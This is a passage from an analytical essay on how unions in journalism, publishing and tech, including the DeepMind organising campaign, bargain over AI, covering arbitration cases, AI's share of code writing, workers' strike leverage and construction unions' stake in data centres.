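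The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. In 2026 Politico agreed to shut down the report-builder and never revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. NewsGuild did not mention any compensation, or any jobs that the settlement saved or restored.

The union got more than the notice clause alone would have given it. If Politico had waited 60 days, bargained and assigned an editor to each product, it might have been able to keep both products. The case was also unusually strong, because the company gave no notice and published errors that anyone could see. An employer that attended every meeting and had someone briefly check the output would be harder to beat.

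Enforcement was also slow. The arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025, 15 months after the first grievances, and the remedy took longer still. A late result was still worthwhile for a newsroom that wanted a faulty product withdrawn, but an engineer who had lost a job in breach of a notice clause would probably have found another, or left the industry, before the ruling.

NewsGuild calls this one of the first major American arbitration rulings on how AI affects journalists' work. Arbitration awards are often private, so the others are hard to count. One well-documented award is very little evidence about whether the terms in 85 to 90 contracts hold, and even less about how an arbitrator would treat ZeniMax's promise that AI will not replace workers. Some employers may also be following their clauses without any dispute, which would produce no ruling.

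A case about moving work abroad may be a better guide to what happens when jobs are at stake. Oxford University Press laid off 13 American workers in 2024, just over two weeks after they ratified their first contract, and transferred their work to Britain. America's Work Force Union Podcast's *OUP USA Guild's Arbitration Win* reports that the publisher claimed a lack of work and refused the union's requests for information. The union built its case from interviews with the laid-off workers and their former colleagues.

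In September 2026 the arbitrator ruled that the publisher had broken the contract. The two sides were to negotiate a remedy, and the arbitrator would impose one by November if they failed, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Oxford University Press Workers Win Historic Offshoring Case* (2026). The union wanted all 13 posts back. The contract terms it won under limit offshoring and the use of people outside the bargaining unit, so they protect the work itself, not just the right to hear about changes. Similar terms that named AI could be stronger than a notice clause. But the workers waited about two years for a ruling, and restoring a post helps the person who lost it only if they still want to return.

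Unions without a suitable clause have to rely on the law. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the federal labour board against Llama Productions, arguing that the company should have bargained before it replaced human performers' work with AI. If a contract already requires bargaining, the union can make the simpler argument to an arbitrator that the employer broke its promise.

DeepMind's organisers would face a further difficulty in Britain, where courts do not normally enforce a collective agreement unless it is in writing and includes a statement that both sides intend it to be legally binding. Terms on pay or severance usually bind the employer anyway, because they become part of each employee's contract, but a promise to consult the union before deploying a new model might not bind it. If Google agreed to an ethics body or advance notice of military contracts, the unions would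 have to rely on publicity and the threat of a strike unless Google also agreed to make those terms legally enforceable.

### Time and money, or jobs

Critics can fairly object that AI clauses give workers time and money without saving their jobs. Politico's journalists got rid of two products, not a plan for layoffs. NewsGuild said their bargaining unit had over 270 people in December 2025 and over 225 in its later statement on the remedy. It didn't explain the difference, and AI may have had nothing to do with it. But a clause on AI tools would not have stopped Politico from shrinking the newsroom for other reasons.

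Unions have several replies. Much of what tech workers are asking for is time and money, as the Google petition shows. In The Markup's *Fearing AI will take their jobs, workers plan a long battle* (2025), SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that organising lets workers make employers negotiate over AI instead of simply introducing it. The union has much less to negotiate about once a company has rebuilt a team around a tool.

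Notice also gives members time to resist. In the summer of 2025, hospital managers at the University of California's San Diego and San Francisco campuses announced layoffs. UPTE says its members held mass meetings, joined pickets and spoke to the press, and that managers reversed most of the cuts. The new contract was not yet in force, so the protests seem to have worked without its layoff terms. UPTE published no figures on jobs saved, and two other unions were also protesting. Still, the episode supports the unions' view that a contract works best when members are ready to defend it.

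The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* says unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against job displacement. The dockworkers' ban on full automation is a good example of protection against displacement. However, the institute also wants Congress to strengthen bargaining rights, and existing contracts don't cover the roughly nine in ten American workers who have no union representation.

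Even a strong contract mainly protects people who already have jobs. An employer can hire fewer young people, as many did in the American payroll study, without breaking any of these clauses. It could also shrink a team from 40 people to 30 without laying anyone off, by not replacing those who leave. To save those jobs, a union would have to bargain over staffing levels, for example by requiring the company to replace people who leave. Neither the Google petition nor the DeepMind campaign includes that demand.

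## Whether AI weakens the workers' bargaining power

An employer has little reason to promise minimum staffing levels, or any other expensive term, unless refusing would harm it more than agreeing. Workers can harm a company that refuses by stopping work, resigning or embarrassing it in public. They have less leverage if the company can easily replace them.

| Kind of pressure | What it costs the employer | What AI could change |
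|---|---|---|
| Strike | Lost sales or late products | AI agents do part of the strikers' work |
| Resignation | Recruitment, training and lost knowledge | The company needs fewer replacements |
| Bad publicity | Lost customers and recruits, and attention from politicians | Very little |

Suppose 20 engineers who each earn £2,000 a week go on strike for four weeks. If they maintain a billing system that runs without them, the company saves £160,000 in wages and loses almost nothing. If they are finishing a product that would earn £5 million a week, and the strike delays it by only a week, the company loses far more than it saves. But if AI agents could finish the product during the strike, the engineers would have about as little bargaining power as if they maintained the billing system.

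### The case that leverage is running out

The job market turned against tech workers before AI could do much of their work. In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026), JS Tan, co-author of the book *Against Tech Oligarchy*, says companies became less willing to spend on pay and perks after interest rates rose in 2022. Tan thinks employers also cut AI ethics, diversity and content moderation teams to regain control over a restless workforce.

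His co-author, Clarissa Redwine, said that organising then fell to perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, before concerns about AI revived it. Both are organisers describing their own movement, and they gave no figures. But their account suggests that a weak job market gives workers more reason to want protection while making them more afraid to ask for it.

AI has since taken over most code writing at Google and Anthropic. It generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, with human developers reviewing the results, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its code by May 2026, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*. Internal documents described in TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its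 new code* show that Meta wanted AI agents to assist with 55% of code changes in some groups by the end of 2025.

In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the journalist Garrison Lovely applies the argument to the researchers who build these systems. They are among the most expensive and least replaceable workers in the world, but their employers' main goal is AI that can do AI research by itself. If the companies succeed, they can buy computer chips instead of hiring researchers, though Lovely thought full automation would take longer than the year some people were predicting. He told the researchers that "your leverage goes away first, then ours" in the week the DeepMind union vote became public.

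Google has since given his argument some support. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI that helps design, train and debug its successors has been a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

If workers are losing leverage, they should get a contract while they still have some. Contracts expire, so organising early would delay the loss of bargaining power more than prevent it. The University of California's contract sets raises for four years, and a union whose members had become easy to replace in that time would have much less leverage in the next negotiation. Hurrying is also risky in Britain, because a lost ballot means a three-year wait.

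### How replaceable the researchers are

Google still appears to need its workers. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on one of its models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved.

The Chinese business site Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI was completing 91.3% of code changes at DeepMind by September. But only 11.9% of the requests to add changes to the shared code were fully autonomous, meaning that a person had given instructions fewer than three times. In the other 88.1%, which is the most quoted figure, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts.

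This is good evidence that DeepMind could not run without engineers, but only weak evidence of how many it needs. A change that took three short instructions counts the same as one that took a week of rewriting. If better tools halved the human time spent on every change, Google could produce the same code with half the engineering hours, and the figure could still be 88%.

Research ideas seem harder to automate than code. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human researchers' technique did, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is early evidence from a single technique,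 and newer models may do better. Still, the results support the DeepMind employees who think they have some time left.

Outsiders will struggle to tell when that time is up. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A union would have a similar problem judging its members' leverage from company announcements. It could learn more by asking members which tasks they had stopped doing.

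Supporters of the DeepMind union also told Steinhorn that the technology changes too quickly for the company to train newcomers, because a model may be obsolete by the time they have learned to work on it. But if knowledge of a model goes out of date within months, experienced staff also lose much of their advantage over a well-qualified recruit. Judgement about which experiments to run remains valuable, though fewer people have it.

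AI could even increase the leverage of the engineers who remain. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in output per engineer, according to PulseAugur. When one engineer directs agents that do the work of several people, that engineer's absence can delay much more work. In most routine programming, the effect is probably small because a colleague can take over the agents the same afternoon. It is larger when the engineer knows things that colleagues don't, such as why the last three training runs failed.

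### What DeepMind's founders got for their scarcity

Workers with scarce skills can sometimes win promises from a company without a union, but they may need one to make the company keep those promises. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much. Lovely recounts that Zuckerberg had refused to guarantee an independent ethics board. Google agreed to one, and to a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology.

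The board met once, in 2015. Two years later the founders tried to break away from Google. Google responded by giving them and their staff higher salaries and larger share awards. The founders stayed, and Google now sells AI to the Pentagon.

They were probably among the hardest people in the industry to replace, and they had negotiated before giving up control. Their experience suggests that being hard to replace may not protect a researcher's principles. Google could afford to pay them enough to stay, and it would presumably do the same for a handful of researchers today. A union makes this harder by negotiating for everyone at once, though its members could still take the money.

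### Project Maven and the 2024 dismissals

The workers who protested against Project Maven in 2018 got what they asked for, though a few resigned. Google published its pledge on weapons and let the contract lapse in 2019. Palantir, a data analysis company with many military customers, then took over the work.

Google did not have to give up much. Its cloud chief had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. AI researchers were scarce and other companies were eager to hire them, so a long dispute could have cost Google more than the contract would earn.

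In April 2024, protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California to demand that the company drop Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people, saying that all of them had taken part in disrupting its offices.

Google's employees probably lost some power between 2018 and 2024, since the job market had weakened and the company had become less tolerant of protest. But the two cases are weak evidence of this because they differed in other ways. Nimbus was worth more than 100 times as much as Maven, though Google had to share it with Amazon, and its terms forbade a shutdown. The 50 people in the Nimbus case were also fewer than one in 3,000 of Alphabet's employees, whereas the Maven petition had thousands of signatures. Even a petition as large as the one in 2018 might have failed against Nimbus.

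AI can explain very little of the change. Six months after the dismissals, it still generated only a quarter of Google's new code, which human developers reviewed. Google's reason for dismissing the protesters was not that software could do their jobs. If engineers have lost leverage since 2018, most of the loss came from the job market, the size of the contracts and management's attitude.

Staff have since tried to cooperate across companies. Early in 2026, Lovely reports, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a letter opposing the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Cooperation is a sensible response to the problem of Palantir, because a customer can easily replace one supplier but not all of them. But the signatories gave up little by signing, and both companies later signed agreements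 with the Pentagon.

### The New York Times strike

The New York Times Tech Guild was a recognised union with a clear deadline and members willing to strike. It had been negotiating for more than two years without reaching a first contract, and wanted better pay, rules on working from home and a guarantee against dismissal without just cause. Its members walked out on 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election, when the newspaper expected some of its heaviest traffic of the year.

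The strike lasted a week, so each striker lost about 2% of a year's pay. Tan told Blanc that participation was high and support grew on the picket line, yet nothing major broke, so the strike didn't create the pressure the union had counted on. The two sides agreed on a contract the following month, with raises and protection against dismissal without just cause. The strike may have helped by showing how united the members were, even though it did not stop the newspaper from publishing. But the talks might have ended at about the same time without it.

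Tan explains that a factory stops when its workers walk out, but software keeps earning money after the people who wrote it stop work. Many tech workers are also building features that will earn nothing until later. Redwine concludes that a union should first find out which teams could cause immediate trouble by walking out, because this will vary by company. Engineers who repair a payment system at night are more likely candidates than a team designing next year's app.

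AI could weaken those engineers in particular. An agent that diagnoses and repairs common faults would help a company get through a short strike, especially if managers can supervise it. The Times managed its election coverage without such agents, and a similar strike in 2026 might well cause even less disruption.

### The research strikes

DeepMind's organisers have threatened research strikes. Staff would hold back important improvements but keep making smaller updates to avoid detection, according to the Guardian's May report, which Lovely quotes. The organisers aim to win the pledge on weapons, the ethics body and the right to refuse work.

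The staff have so far lost nothing by making the threat, and Google has not granted any of these demands. No one appears to have begun a research strike. Sofia Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant work, but added that she was not saying a strike was close.

A research strike could avoid the difficulty the Times workers had. DeepMind competes to release better models every few months, so work on the next model is valuable even though it earns nothing today. If a strike by a few dozen researchers delayed a release by several weeks, customers might choose a competitor's model.

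But the secrecy is a serious flaw. Google cannot give in to pressure it does not notice, and managers may blame a late model on a failed experiment, so the staff would eventually have to announce what they were doing. British law also protects industrial action only if the union has held a ballot and given the employer notice, so staff who secretly worked below their ability would risk dismissal without that protection.

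An open strike would be safer for the workers but would give Google time to prepare. Google could move projects to its researchers in California, who belong to no recognised union, and give routine experiments to AI agents. The strikers would need colleagues elsewhere to refuse the extra work.

### Ordinary engineers and elite researchers

A typical engineer at Meta or Google has less individual leverage than a DeepMind researcher, because many unemployed people could do the job, AI tools already do part of it, and the company has shown that it can cut thousands of such jobs and keep operating. These engineers have to rely more on acting in large numbers, on the law and on publicity. Publicity worked fairly well against Meta's recording software, and AI does not make bad publicity less embarrassing for a company.

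The researchers could use some of their leverage to help other workers by insisting on terms that cover everyone, such as guaranteed severance. But a contract for DeepMind's London office would not cover an engineer who works on Google Maps. The researchers have not faced layoffs, so they would be taking a risk mainly for other people. Some might take it because they expect to need the same protection in a few years.

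Staff at other laboratories may have different reasons to organise. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic were interested in organising because they worried about company governance that would concentrate power. They might care little about a campaign over pay, even though they have as much leverage as anyone in the industry.

### Unions that gain from AI

Tech workers cannot assume that other unions will help them, because building data centres has given electricians, plumbers and carpenters a lot of work during a poor period for construction. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that private spending on non-residential construction in the United States, excluding data centres, was down nearly 8% in June from a year earlier. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all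 of that month's growth.

In Northern Virginia, building data centres has given members of a local branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers many more hours and let the branch take on hundreds of apprentices. Construction pays well by the hour, but workers often have gaps between projects, so several years of steady work matter a lot to them. Their unions have fought proposals to pause data-centre construction. In March, a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI to train workers.

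Some unions outside construction also work with AI companies. The American Federation of Teachers has joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in a programme that trains schoolteachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill for a national pause on data centres, but said her union did not support a pause. Union members may also have a financial interest in AI's success through the stock market, whatever they think of the technology.

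The disagreement became public in the late summer. Don Slaiman, who coordinates political work for the Virginia electricians' branch, wrote in the New York Times that people who enjoy streaming films and talking to chatbots should support data centres. Tyler Turner, president of a union for office and professional workers, replied in the Guardian that unions should jointly oppose them because of the technology they make possible. Each was defending his members' jobs. Building data centres gives electricians work, but the computers inside may later do office workers' jobs. A pause in construction would take work from electricians and could protect office workers.

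This division leaves tech workers without a powerful ally, the construction unions. AI companies need data centres urgently, and a construction strike delays them at once, whereas a website may keep running for weeks after its programmers walk out. In April, the construction unions announced a labour agreement covering a Michigan data-centre campus for Oracle and OpenAI, while Oracle was refusing to deal with its laid-off staff as a group.
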